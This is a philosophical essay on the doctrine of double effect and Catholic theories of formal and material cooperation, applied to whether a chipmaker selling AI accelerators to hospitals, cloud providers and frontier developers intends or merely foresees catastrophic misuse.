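# The doctrine of double effect applied to sellers of general-purpose goods

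## What is the doctrine of double effect?

The doctrine of double effect is the principle in moral philosophy that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The doctrine developed in Catholic moral theology. Secular philosophers now use it too, mostly in arguments about war and medicine. For example, they use it to discuss whether a pilot may bomb a munitions factory next to houses, or whether a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb.

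Sellers appear less often in examples of the doctrine, but the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, describes someone who sells a life-saving medicine to millions of people, a very small number of whom will die of rare allergic reactions. The seller foresees those deaths but does not intend them, and the medicine saves many lives. It is much less obvious what the doctrine implies for someone who sells computer chips, when any harm depends on what a buyer chooses to do with them and could be catastrophic.

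### Aquinas on self-defence

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, and specifically to the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense* in his *Summa Theologica*. Aquinas held that a private person may never intend to kill, and Augustine, an earlier authority, had rejected private killing in self-defence. Aquinas had to reconcile these views with scripture, which excuses a householder who kills a thief breaking in, and with the jurists, who allowed people to meet force with force.

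Aquinas answered that a single act can have two effects, and that the person acting may intend one and leave the other "beside the intention". What a person intends determines what kind of act it is morally. The defender intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death lies outside that intention, so the act is self-preservation and not murder. Even with a good intention, though, the act is unlawful if the defender uses more violence than he needs. Aquinas requires only that the force be proportionate to its purpose. Later writers replaced this with a broader test that weighs the act's good effects against its bad ones.

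Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas stated the modern doctrine. *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (Mangan, 1949) reports that several early commentators, and the Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso in 1937, read Aquinas as letting a defender choose killing as a means, so long as he does not want it for its own sake. On that reading, Aquinas permits what the modern doctrine forbids. Mangan answers that Aquinas also allows soldiers and officers of the law to "intend" a death for the sake of the common good. A death intended for the sake of something else is a means, so Aquinas's word must cover means as well as final goals. When he says that a private defender may not intend a death, he therefore rules out killing as a means too. I think this is the better reading, though the later doctrine does not depend on it.

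### The four conditions

By the twentieth century the manuals of moral theology gave the doctrine a section of its own. Mangan's wording has become the standard one. A person may do something that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
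3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one. (This is the means principle.)
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. (This is the proportionality condition.)

The ban on intending the harm and the ban on using it as a means overlap, because most writers count a person's means among the things that person intends. The New Catholic Encyclopedia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes, separates them by stating the second in terms of causes, so that the good effect must flow from the act at least as immediately as the bad effect does. It also adds a requirement missing from Mangan's list, that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

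The traditional Catholic version absolutely prohibits intentionally killing an innocent person. A weaker, secular version is also possible, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. Applying either version takes judgment. Mangan calls the principle a guide to prudent judgment and "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and concedes that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions.

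### What counts as intending something

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) defines the distinction between intended and foreseen effects that most of the later debate uses. In the strict sense, people intend both the end they aim at and the means they aim at to achieve it, even if they regret the means. They merely foresee any other effects they expect the act to have.

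One can distinguish what an agent intends from what he merely foresees by questioning him. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her best-known example, as shortened in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping water, he says he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action and names something he intends in doing what he described before. Replenishing the supply is his end. Asking "How?" identifies his means, since he replenishes the supply by pumping and pumps by moving his arm. The pump also clicks out a rhythm as he works, but the clicking is not part of the answer to either question.

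In a harder version of Anscombe's case, somebody has poisoned the source, and the man at the pump knows that the water will kill the people in the house. Suppose he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. The poisoning is then not one of his reasons for pumping, even though he knows about it. Anscombe then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say, and plainly they can't. If the man had passed over a clean well to pump from the poisoned one when his job gave him no reason to, his answer would be hard to believe.

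The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber bombs a city to kill civilians, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The strategic bomber (the Stanford Encyclopedia calls him the tactical bomber) bombs a military target, such as an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The two raids may kill the same number of people, and both pilots may be equally sure that they will. But the terror bomber can't explain how he means to weaken the enemy's resolve without mentioning the deaths, whereas the strategic bomber can explain his whole plan, from the release of the bombs to the shortage of shells at the front, without mentioning them.

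If the civilians had all left town the night before, the strategic bomber would still have achieved his aim by destroying the factory, but the terror bomber would have failed. The chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* applies the same test to a terrorist who plants a bomb only to damage property. She may be as sure of causing death as someone who intends to kill, yet "her action will not have failed if no one dies". Critics object that a clever agent could describe almost any harm as outside the plan in this way, which is the closeness problem, but the two bombers are a clear enough case to start from.

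### Certain harms and possible ones

The strategic bomber is sure that people will die, but most sellers think only that harm might follow, and perhaps that it probably won't.

Whether someone intends a death does not depend on how likely he thinks it is. A sniper who fires from a great distance intends to kill his target even if he thinks he will probably miss. The strategic bomber is certain that his bombs will cause deaths, but he does not intend them. So "I didn't intend it" and "it probably won't happen" are separate defences, and a person may have only one of them.

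In "Mr Truman's Degree", her pamphlet against Oxford's honorary degree for the president who ordered the atomic bombings, Anscombe says that anyone who attacks many military targets, as carefully as possible, is certain to kill some innocent people, but that this is not murder. She adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder", so an agent cannot avoid the charge by declining to think about what might happen. *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints part of the pamphlet.

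Likelihood matters mainly to the proportionality condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Cataldo, a writer on Catholic health care ethics, finds that the tradition considers five factors in applying this condition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the agent's duty to prevent it is. A remote possibility of harm therefore needs a less serious reason than a certainty of the same harm. Judging likelihood's effect on proportionality is much harder when the possible harm is enormous, and Cataldo's list gives no rule for weighing how bad an effect is against how likely it is.

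Intention can affect how likely a harm is, because someone who aims at a harm will work to make it happen. Foot illustrates this with two cases. The driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five men and towards one merely foresees that man's death. If the man finds a foothold at the side of the tunnel and lives, the driver can be glad, and would not get down and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a riot needs him to die, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge must have him killed some other way. Foot did not think this vindicates the doctrine, since it leaves open whether aiming at a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it when the probabilities are equal.

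The doctrine is harder to apply to anyone who deals in risks, because a person can intend a risk of harm without intending the harm. A surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a dying patient does not intend the patient's death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the surgeon does intend to expose the patient to a risk of death, because the risky operation is the means of escaping a greater risk. We can therefore ask "Why?" about a risk as well as about a harm, and the answers may differ.

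### Why "I only foresaw it" is not enough

The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm. An act can be wrong because the reason for it is too slight, even if the act is innocent in itself and the harm is neither the agent's aim nor the agent's means. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor aims only to relieve pain, but nobody would accept that as a justification.

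Foot's example is closer to this report's subject because it involves a sale. Merchants sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous, and innocent people died. Foot says this really happened, and she compares the merchants with imaginary gravediggers who pass on the same oil to get orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths. The merchants did not plan anyone's death, but Foot holds that they are still murderers, because earning a living is not a serious enough reason to kill people, whether one intends the deaths or only foresees them.

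The same reasoning can count against a much more respectable seller. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre observes that a small risk of fatal allergic reactions is acceptable in a medicine that saves lives but might be far less acceptable in an acne treatment. The cases differ only in the benefit, since the seller's intentions towards the people who die are the same in both.

Many modern writers also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. *Responsibility in world business* (Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, 2004) applies this requirement to companies. A company must try to prevent or minimise its harmful side effects, and must have had no alternative that would have produced fewer of them. The book uses the principle mainly to assign responsibility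 and only secondarily to grant permission, so a company is responsible for the side effects it could foresee even when it was right to go ahead.

### A chipmaker and three customers

Suppose a company sells the same accelerator, a chip for the parallel arithmetic involved in training and running AI models, to three customers. A hospital group uses it to help read scans. A cloud company installs it in a data centre and rents it out by the hour to users the chipmaker never meets. The cloud company may know little more about these users than their payment card details. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, wants the chips to train its next model.

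An accelerator is a general-purpose good because it has many uses, most of them harmless, and the buyer chooses among them. The merchants' oil, by contrast, was dangerous to anyone who cooked with it. Selling a chip also looks like a morally indifferent act. If asked why it sells to the hospital group, the chipmaker would cite revenue, and then wages, dividends and the cost of designing the next chip. It seems it could give the same reasons for the other two sales, and none of those reasons involves a catastrophe. At first sight, that puts the chipmaker on the strategic bomber's side of the line, although the oil merchants would have given much the same reasons.

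These sales could lead to catastrophe in two ways. On the malicious route, a buyer or user means to do harm. For example, someone might rent time on the cloud company's chips, use it to help design a pathogen, and release the pathogen to kill people. On the reckless route, nobody wants the outcome. The frontier developer might train a system it does not know how to control, perhaps because it fears that a rival will build one first, and the system might do enormous damage. Either customer's purchase could lead to catastrophe by either route, since a thief could steal the frontier developer's model and use it to kill, and one of the cloud company's users could be careless without being malicious.

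In the article after the one on self-defence, Aquinas asks whether a person who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He answers that someone who causes a death while pursuing a lawful occupation is guilty if they did not take due care, but not if they did. By that standard, a developer on the reckless route could be guilty without intending to harm anyone, and so, perhaps, could a supplier who took no care over the sale.

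The difference between the routes matters because the doctrine concerns intention. On the malicious route, somebody intends the catastrophe, so the question is whether the seller shares that intention or only contributes to someone else's acting on it. Nobody intends the catastrophe on the reckless route, so an objection to the sale has to rest on the risk itself and on whether anyone had a good enough reason to take it.

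## What did the tradition say about selling things that can be misused?

Aquinas discussed the makers of goods that can be misused while asking whether women sin by adorning themselves. He considered the objection that, if they do, the people who make cosmetics and finery must sin too. He replied by sorting crafts according to what people can do with the products (*Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*, New Advent edition).

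Aquinas says that a craftsman sins by making goods, such as idols, that nobody can use without sin, because he directly gives other people an occasion to sin. It is no sin to make goods that people can use well or badly, "such as swords, arrows, and the like". Aquinas does not call it unlawful to make goods that people mostly use badly, but he follows Plato in saying that the governing authority should get rid of the trade.

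Accelerators belong in the same class as swords. They would belong with idols only if nobody could use them innocently, but a hospital can use one to read scans. They don't look like mostly misused goods either, since most of their uses are harmless. Someone who thought that most AI computing did harm could disagree, but even then, on Aquinas's view, the government would have the duty to act, and the manufacturer's trade would not be unlawful in itself.

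Aquinas considers how often a product is misused but not how much harm the misuse does. If one accelerator in a million helped to cause a catastrophe, his test would still put accelerators in the same class as swords, however many people died. The test is a reasonable way to sort weapons that kill a few people at a time, but it doesn't help with a product whose rare misuse could be enormously destructive.

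Aquinas's reply also concerns a craft as a whole, and someone practising a lawful craft can still make something they should not. He allows that the makers of adornments may sin by "inventing means that are superfluous and fantastic", and he quotes John Chrysostom, a bishop of the early Church, complaining that even shoemakers and clothiers had used their skills to serve lust. By analogy, a system that a chipmaker designs around one customer's project may need to be judged separately from the standard accelerator.

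Aquinas's largest omission is the seller who knows what a particular buyer is planning. A smith does nothing wrong by making swords, but it doesn't follow that he may sell one to a man who has just said he will kill his brother with it. Later moralists took up this question. In *Theologia Moralis Universa*, a manual published in a 1734 edition, Antoine asks when it is a sin to sell or give someone a lawful thing while foreseeing that the person will misuse it, or thinking that he probably will.

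Antoine treats such a sale as a possible sin of scandal, which in moral theology means leading another person into sin. Other writers treat it as cooperation in another person's wrongdoing. EWTN's *Morality of Cooperation in Evil*, for example, classes selling a weapon to someone who then commits murder with it as "mediate" cooperation, meaning that the seller provides a means but takes no part in the act.

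### The servant and the ladder

To cooperate, in this technical sense, is to help with a wrong that someone else has planned and controls. Almost everyone does it. A grocer sells food to gluttons, and a bus driver can be fairly sure that some passengers plan to do something wrong. It is hard to say when such help is wrong, since the helper would often prefer that the wrong not happen.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned as too lax a proposition about a servant who helps his master climb through a window to violate a young woman. The servant offers his shoulders for the climb, and many times carries the ladder or opens the door. Under the proposition, number 51 in the English text in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, he commits no mortal sin if he acts from fear of considerable harm, such as ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal.

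The servant is much like a reluctant seller. He need not want the crime, he may gain nothing from it except keeping his job, and a ladder is harmless in most people's hands. After the condemnation, a Catholic could no longer hold that fear of losing his job was enough to excuse him. The pope did not explain why. In *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, a 2021 lecture, the Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery takes the mention of mortal sin to suggest that the help was of a kind that is always wrong. A simpler possible explanation is that angry looks and a lost job are far too slight a reason for helping with such a crime.

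Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian priest, gave the definitions of formal and material cooperation that later textbooks adopted. He wrote that cooperation is formal, and always sinful, when it contributes to the other person's bad will. It is material when it contributes only to the other person's bad action, "beside the intention" of the helper. Aquinas had used the same phrase for the attacker's death in a case of self-defence.

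Liguori permits material cooperation if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself, the helper has a just reason for it, and that reason is proportionate to the gravity of the other person's sin and to how closely the help is connected with carrying it out.

A seller can appeal to the good that a sale does only if the sale is material cooperation. No benefit can justify formal cooperation because, according to Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012), double effect applies only to acts that are good or neutral to begin with, and formal cooperation is neither.

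### What makes cooperation formal

The important verb in Liguori's definition is the Latin *concurrit*, which the American moral theologian Germain Grisez translates as "concurs in" and Flannery translates as "contributes to".

In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* (1997), which Catholic Bridge reproduces, Grisez holds that people cooperate formally if, and only if, they share a bad intention with the wrongdoer. They don't have to share all of the wrongdoer's intentions. In one of his examples, a crime boss wants to burn down a rival's warehouse for revenge, and one of the rival's employees tells her when some highly flammable goods will arrive, because he enjoys watching large fires. He doesn't care about her revenge, but he cooperates formally because they both intend the fire. Helpers can also cooperate formally in a wrong they dislike. Grisez gives the example of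 a staffing agency manager who finds prostitution repugnant but arranges for it because she needs it to win a contract.

Two of Grisez's examples involve supplying criminals. Someone who gives a thief a tool in exchange for a share of the proceeds cooperates formally, because he intends the theft to succeed. In *Living a Christian Life*, an earlier volume, Grisez imagines a gun store owner who learns that a regular customer uses his purchases to carry out contract killings. If the owner keeps selling to him simply for profit, he cooperates only materially. But Grisez adds that the owner would "hardly be justified", so a seller who doesn't cooperate formally may still be doing something seriously wrong.

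Flannery thinks Liguori meant something wider by formal cooperation. Liguori considers a servant who, out of grave fear of his master, writes or carries love letters to the master's mistress. He says the servant cooperates formally because he fosters the master's lust, and he does not suppose that the servant shares it. Flannery's explanation is that the wrongdoer's intention gives sense to a whole scene of people, objects and actions, so he thinks anyone whose action gets its sense from that intention cooperates formally.

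Flannery's main examples concern abortion, which he takes to be wrong, though a reader can substitute another act. A medical student who opposes abortion hands the doctor instruments because he is afraid of failing his internship. Flannery says the student cooperates formally even though he doesn't share the doctor's intention. A receptionist keeps people out of the room, as he does during every procedure. His cooperation is material, because keeping people out makes sense whatever is happening inside. A second receptionist does the same job but is committed to the abortion going ahead, so he cooperates formally.

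The two readings can classify the same sale differently. Suppose a buyer tells the chipmaker that he is designing a pathogen to kill people, and orders a cluster of accelerators built to his specification for the work. The chipmaker dislikes the plan but builds the cluster and takes full payment on delivery, so it loses nothing if the pathogen never works.

On Grisez's reading, the sale looks like material cooperation. His closest case is a secretary who types her employer's dishonest letters and corrects the grammar. Her cooperation is material until she suggests a change that makes a lie more believable, because she then intends the lie to succeed. Similarly, the chipmaker would cooperate formally once its engineers began suggesting ways to speed up the design of the pathogen. On Flannery's reading, the sale is probably formal cooperation from the start, because the cluster's layout gets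 its meaning from the buyer's plan, as the instruments on the doctor's tray get theirs from the doctor's.

The chipmaker acts wrongly on both readings, since no amount of revenue could justify helping with mass murder. The classification matters in practice when the sale also does a lot of good. Suppose a frontier developer orders a cluster for a training run that the chipmaker has strong reason to think reckless. The medical research that the new model might speed up counts in favour of the sale if building the cluster is material cooperation, but is irrelevant if building it is formal cooperation.

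It is unclear, though, whether anyone can cooperate formally with recklessness. The developer is at fault for accepting a risk, and it may intend nothing worse than a successful training run. If formal cooperation requires a shared bad intention, as Grisez says in 1997, there may be none here. But *Living a Christian Life* also counts cooperation as formal when the helper's plan includes another person's success in carrying out an objectively wrong choice. A reckless training run could be such a choice, even though nobody wants the disaster. On that definition, a chipmaker whose plan included the run going ahead would cooperate formally.

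Flannery has the better account of the love letters, but concedes that Liguori's examples do not fit any one rule. Liguori says that a servant who takes small gifts of food to a prostitute does something intrinsically evil, yet he calls holding a ladder or opening a strongbox for a thief "truly indifferent". He also says that one person's wickedness cannot make another's indifferent act evil. If that is right, the medical student who hands over the instruments cooperates only materially. Some later moralists accepted this result and made a shared intention the only test. Flannery suggests that Liguori may not have gone that far because Innocent XI, when he condemned Proposition 51, had treated carrying the ladder as a mortal sin even for a frightened servant.

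In 1968, Roger Roy proposed a narrower reading than either of these. He argued that Liguori counts cooperation as formal only if the helper also encourages the wrongdoer's bad will. He relied on a passage about theft, where Liguori says that someone who positively influenced the thief's will would concur formally in his sin. On this reading, a seller who supplies a buyer who has already decided to do wrong does not cooperate formally. Grisez replies that the passage is about causing the thief to sin, and that Liguori's definition contains no such condition.

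Flannery's test is hard to apply to sellers because the result depends on how one describes the sale. Carrying letters is part of a servant's ordinary work and makes sense whatever the letters contain. By the standard Flannery applies to the first receptionist, the servant with the love letters ought to be cooperating materially. Similarly, a chipmaker can describe the same delivery as filling an order or as equipping a pathogen laboratory.

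A test of shared intention also runs into the closeness problem, because people can agree on the definition and still disagree about how much a helper intends. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre, in *Cooperation with Evil* (2022), defines formal cooperation as sharing a wrongful intention, which is close to Grisez's definition. It considers a midwife who passes instruments during an abortion and says that she only wants to keep her job. The Centre concludes that she cooperates formally, because she also intends, however reluctantly, to enable the doctor to perform the abortion. Flannery reaches the same verdict about his medical student but denies that the student shares the doctor's intention.

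### Weighing the reasons for a sale

If a sale is material cooperation, the seller needs a proportionate reason for it. Grisez accepts Liguori's three conditions but makes four criticisms of Liguori's wording of the third.

Grisez's first objection is that Liguori has the helper compare the wrong things. Liguori weighs the reason for helping against how grave the wrong is and how closely the help is connected to it. Grisez says the helper should weigh that reason against the reasons for not helping, which depend only partly on gravity and closeness.

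Second, Liguori leaves out most of the other harm that helping a wrongdoer can do. Grisez describes a buyer for a grocery chain who purchases produce from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. The purchases support the growers, but they also dull the buyer's sense of the injustice, and nobody would take him seriously if he campaigned against it. Help from respectable people can also reassure wrongdoers and lead others to join in. A chipmaker that depends on frontier AI developers for its revenue could find it harder to see the dangers of their work, or to warn anyone about them.

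Grisez's third criticism is that the strength of the reasons against helping also depends on factors missing from Liguori's formula, namely the size of the harm, how likely it is, how sure the helper is of his own judgement, and whether refusing would prevent the wrong. (Liguori does briefly mention this last point elsewhere.) Grisez notes that the number of victims and the gravity of the sin usually vary independently. This matters for reckless customers. A developer that sincerely believes its precautions are good enough may be guilty of very little, even if its mistake kills many people. A formula that uses the gravity of the sin could therefore make selling to that developer seem easy to justify.

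Finally, Liguori does not explain how to tell whether a reason is proportionate. Grisez thinks no one could do this by measurement, because the different goods at stake have no common scale. He instead recommends that helpers list the reasons on both sides, look for emotional motives distorting their judgement, and then apply the Golden Rule to each group affected. A chipmaker would have to ask whether it would accept the risk if it were among those exposed and had no share in the profits. Two conscientious sellers could follow every step and still disagree about whether a reason is proportionate.

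Grisez also departs from Liguori by holding that closeness to the wrongdoing matters only because it tends to go with other things, such as the helper's temptation to get more deeply involved. The secretary takes a direct part in her employer's lies, yet she may have a good enough reason to keep typing.

*Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality* (Oderberg 2017) gives closeness a much larger role. David Oderberg, a philosopher at the University of Reading, wants rules about cooperation that courts could apply without relying on Catholic theology. He argues that the ethics of cooperation is double effect applied to people who help with wrongdoing, and he matches their conditions one by one.

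| Condition of double effect | What it requires of a helper | Oderberg's example |
|---|---|---|
| The act is permissible in itself | The helper must not carry out any part of the wrong | A man who joins in a gang rape acts wrongly even if he does so out of fear |
| The agent does not intend the bad effect | The helper must not intend the wrong | Someone who assists a rapist so that the rape will happen shares the guilt |
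| The bad effect is not the means to the good one | The helper's benefit must not come from the wrong | Tom funds a people-trafficking boat and will get double his money back from the proceeds |
| There is a proportionately serious reason | The reason must be more serious the closer and more necessary the help is | Giving a fraudster a password that he can't get elsewhere needs a stronger reason than giving him one that he can |

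The requirement about benefits has no counterpart in Liguori's three conditions, and it is directly relevant to sellers. An ordinary chip sale appears to meet it, at least if the buyer pays with money it already has, because the chipmaker then benefits from the sale and not from anything the buyer does afterwards.

Oderberg argues that morality must allow people to cause some bad effects, within strict limits, because forbidding every act with bad effects would bring ordinary life to a halt. Driving pollutes the air, for example, and dentists cause pain. In his view, double effect states the limits. He adds that it gives a reasonable, systematic way to judge reluctant helpers, and he counts this as indirect support for the doctrine.

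The support is fairly weak. Oderberg calls proportionality by far the most important condition for material cooperation, and someone who rejected the distinction between intended and foreseen harm could keep that condition and agree with many of his verdicts. His scheme also works only if formal cooperation means intending the wrong. If Flannery is right that the medical student cooperates formally without intending the abortion, the student does not break the rule about intention, so his act would have to be wrong in itself. Oderberg, by contrast, gives handing an instrument to a surgeon as an example of close cooperation, and closeness is a matter of degree.

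Oderberg measures closeness by the number of significant causal steps between the help and the wrong. A man who sets up a roadblock for a terrorist weeks before an explosion, and far away from it, is still closely involved if little else has to happen. Many steps usually separate the sale of an accelerator from any catastrophe, and the buyer can sometimes get similar chips elsewhere. On Oderberg's view, both facts mean that the seller needs a less weighty reason for the sale. Grisez thinks the number of steps matters only if it affects something else, such as the likelihood of harm. If a chipmaker foresaw a long but fairly reliable route to disaster, Oderberg would give some weight to the length of the route in the chipmaker's favor, but Grisez would not.

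In *Cooperation with Evil*, the Anscombe Bioethics Centre considers a supplier that sells arms to a government that habitually fights unjust wars. The supplier may be cooperating only materially, since the government might also use the arms in self-defence. But the sale is probably unjustified, given how close it is to the wars, how grave the harm is, the government's record, and the message the sale sends. Firms that make metals, plastics or components with civilian uses are much more remote from the wars, and may find it very difficult to avoid contributing in some way.

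A chipmaker resembles the makers of components when it supplies a cloud company whose users it never meets. When it sells directly to a frontier developer for a particular training run, it is about as close to the run as the arms supplier is to the war. The comparison then depends on the developer's record and on whether the chipmaker has reason to think the run is wrong.

Flannery objects that discussions of cooperation focus on the helper and the wrongdoer and leave out the victim. Aquinas wrote no treatise on cooperation, which Flannery considers an advantage. Aquinas dealt with helpers mainly when he discussed restitution, where he held that anyone who causes an unjust taking owes restitution, even if they don't end up with the goods. A gun store owner could at least pay something to a dead man's family. No chipmaker could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions,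 so if it owes them anything, it has to act before the sale.

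## Does a chip seller intend a catastrophe or only foresee it?

A chipmaker can give the same reasons for filling a frontier developer's order as for any other sale, such as earning revenue and paying to design its next chip. A catastrophe is neither the goal of the sale nor a means to that goal.

To apply the dependence test to that claim, we check whether any part of the agent's plan would fail if the harm, or the risk of it, were absent. If we set the risk aside for now and suppose that the developer's new model never hurts anyone, the developer still pays its bill, the chipmaker still pays its engineers, and the engineers still finish the next chip. A disaster would be more likely to ruin the plan than to help it, because it would kill customers and might lead frightened governments to shut down the remaining ones. The chipmaker's plan works only if nearly everyone survives, whereas the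 strategic bomber's plan works whether or not the civilians near the factory do.

*Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business* (Monge and Hsieh, 2020) discusses a similar seller, an executive who adds encryption to a company's phones while foreseeing that terrorists will use it. The executive could explain the decision by citing customers' privacy and sales, without mentioning terrorists. If terrorists stopped using the phones, the encryption would protect everyone else just as well. A company can therefore be sure that its product will help murderers and still not intend any murder.

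Comparing a chipmaker to a phone company whose customers include terrorists is too favorable to the chipmaker in one respect. Terrorists are such a small part of the phone market that the company wouldn't notice if they all stopped buying. A chipmaker that gets much of its revenue from a few frontier developers would notice if they stopped training models. Its plan may well depend on the activity that could cause a catastrophe, even though it doesn't depend on the catastrophe itself.

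### What to change when imagining the harm away

The result of the dependence test varies with what one changes besides the harm. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who doubted that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters morally, worked this out in his Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences* (1981). He asked whether the two bombers would have been less likely to go ahead if they had believed that no civilians would die.

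If the bombers give up only the belief that civilians will die, both would still fly. The terror bomber still believes, absurdly, that the raid will lower morale, and the strategic bomber still believes that it will destroy the factory. If they also revise every belief causally tied to the deaths, both would call off the raid. The strategic bomber knows that nobody could destroy this factory without killing civilians, so a raid that killed none must have missed. To distinguish the two, Bennett had to let them revise only their beliefs about what the deaths would lead to. The terror bomber would then call off the raid because morale would hold without the deaths, while the strategic bomber would still fly because the factory would still be destroyed.

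A chipmaker needs this restriction as much as the strategic bomber does. Frontier developers pay a lot for accelerators because the chips can train powerful models, which also make a catastrophe possible. A chipmaker that learned that no model trained on its chips could do serious damage might infer that progress had stalled and that orders would soon dry up. But in that case the danger and the revenue both result from the models' power, and the danger doesn't produce the revenue.

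Bennett makes a similar point, that a person can welcome news of a harm as evidence of something else without intending the harm. The strategic bomber will be glad to hear that many civilians died, because the deaths are evidence that his bombs hit the factory. A chipmaker's sales staff might likewise be glad to hear that a customer's latest model had alarmed the experts, because it suggests that the customer will buy more chips.

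### Harm that comes through someone else's choice

All this assumes that double effect applies to the sale. In the standard cases the agent does the damage himself, as a pilot does when his bombs kill civilians, but an accelerator does no damage until somebody else decides how to use it.

Writers on "dual use" (research and technology that can serve good or harmful ends) often assume that the doctrine applies. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, suggests that something is dual-use if people intend it for good but can foresee bad consequences. He recognises that this definition covers nearly everything, even a pen, since someone could use it as a weapon. He also notes that the ban on intending harm settles only the easy cases, such as a researcher deliberately engineering a deadlier pathogen, whom someone should obviously stop. Most of the difficult cases are ones where nobody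 in the laboratory means any harm, and these depend mainly on the proportionality condition.

Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, concludes that dual-use dilemmas are not paradigm instances of double effect. She is mainly concerned with scientists whose published research might help someone make a biological weapon. In a typical case of double effect, the agent foresees the bad effect as certain or highly probable, and it usually follows directly and unavoidably from the act that produces the good effect. In her example, a driver whose brakes fail on a hill swerves away from oncoming traffic and a group of children, towards a single pedestrian. But a scientist with a dual-use result often can't tell how likely misuse is, partly because misuse depends on someone else's decision.

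Another person's decision doesn't by itself take a case outside the doctrine. Uniacke sees "no reason in principle" why it should, and she considers three cases. In the first, a driver hits a pedestrian only because somebody jostles the pedestrian into the car's path. In the second, the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and the person refuses. In the third, a woman takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Uniacke thinks the bartender comes closest to a dual-use case, because she actively does something that helps another person do wrong. Refusing to answer the Gestapo doesn't give them the means to kill the hostage.

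A chipmaker that supplies a cloud company is much like the bartender. It can't identify which user will do harm, but over enough years and customers it may be fairly sure that one will. Because this near-certainty applies to many sales together and not to any single one, there is reason to judge the chipmaker's whole sales policy as well as each shipment. A direct sale to a frontier developer is more like serving a regular whose car is parked outside, because the seller knows the buyer and can see how that particular sale might lead to harm.

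Uniacke argues that people are answerable for what somebody else does if they can reasonably foresee that the other person will bring about the bad effect and they provide the means or opportunity. Such people must take the harm seriously into account before acting, and they have a stronger duty to try to prevent it than people generally have to prevent wrongdoing by others. She has negligent as well as malicious misuse in mind, so this also covers the reckless developer. However, she sides with the seller on intention, because she considers it clear that a person facing a dual-use dilemma does not intend the bad use, even if the eventual user does.

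"I didn't intend it" and "somebody else did it" are different defences. In another chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Thomas Douglas lists them separately, without endorsing either, among the reasons a scientist might give for discounting a possible misuse. A seller may be able to claim the second but not the first. For example, a speculator might bet that stock markets will collapse, then sell a cluster of accelerators at a loss to a reckless developer because he expects the developer's model to cause the collapse by killing many people. The developer makes every decision about the model, but the speculator still intends the disaster, because his bet pays off only if it happens.

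### People who only need to seem dead

A speculator who profits when a catastrophe makes investors panic could still argue that he doesn't need anyone to die, because investors would panic just as much if they merely believed that people had died. If this excuse works, almost anyone could pass the dependence test, so passing it doesn't help the ordinary chipmaker.

Bennett invented the excuse for the terror bomber. To lower morale, the bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be out of action only long enough for people to believe they are dead, and he needs that belief to last only until the enemy gives up. His plan doesn't require the victims to stay dead. He knows they will, but he can call that a further effect that he only foresees. An arsonist could likewise say that he needs the building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays.

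Bennett thought these results absurd, but he could find no account of intention that ruled them out while keeping the verdicts that seem right. For example, suppose a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. It seems fair to say that he intends only to keep it broken up for a month.

Foot had already raised the difficulty with a story about cavers, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes at length. A fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in the exit while flood water rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. The natural reply is that blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him for anyone to intend one without the other,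 but she admitted that it would be hard to say what counts as close enough. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) likewise describes a criterion of closeness as extremely difficult to specify.

### Is a training run close to a catastrophe?

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, begins with the terror bomber's simplest claim, that he intends only the appearance of death. But the bomber has no bombs that merely knock people out, so he means to produce that appearance by killing them, which makes their deaths a step in his plan. He might be just as pleased if by some miracle the bombs stunned everyone, but that shows only that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake. The speculator's excuse fails for the same reason. He has equipped a reckless developer rather than spread a rumour, and he means to start the panic through the resulting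 disaster.

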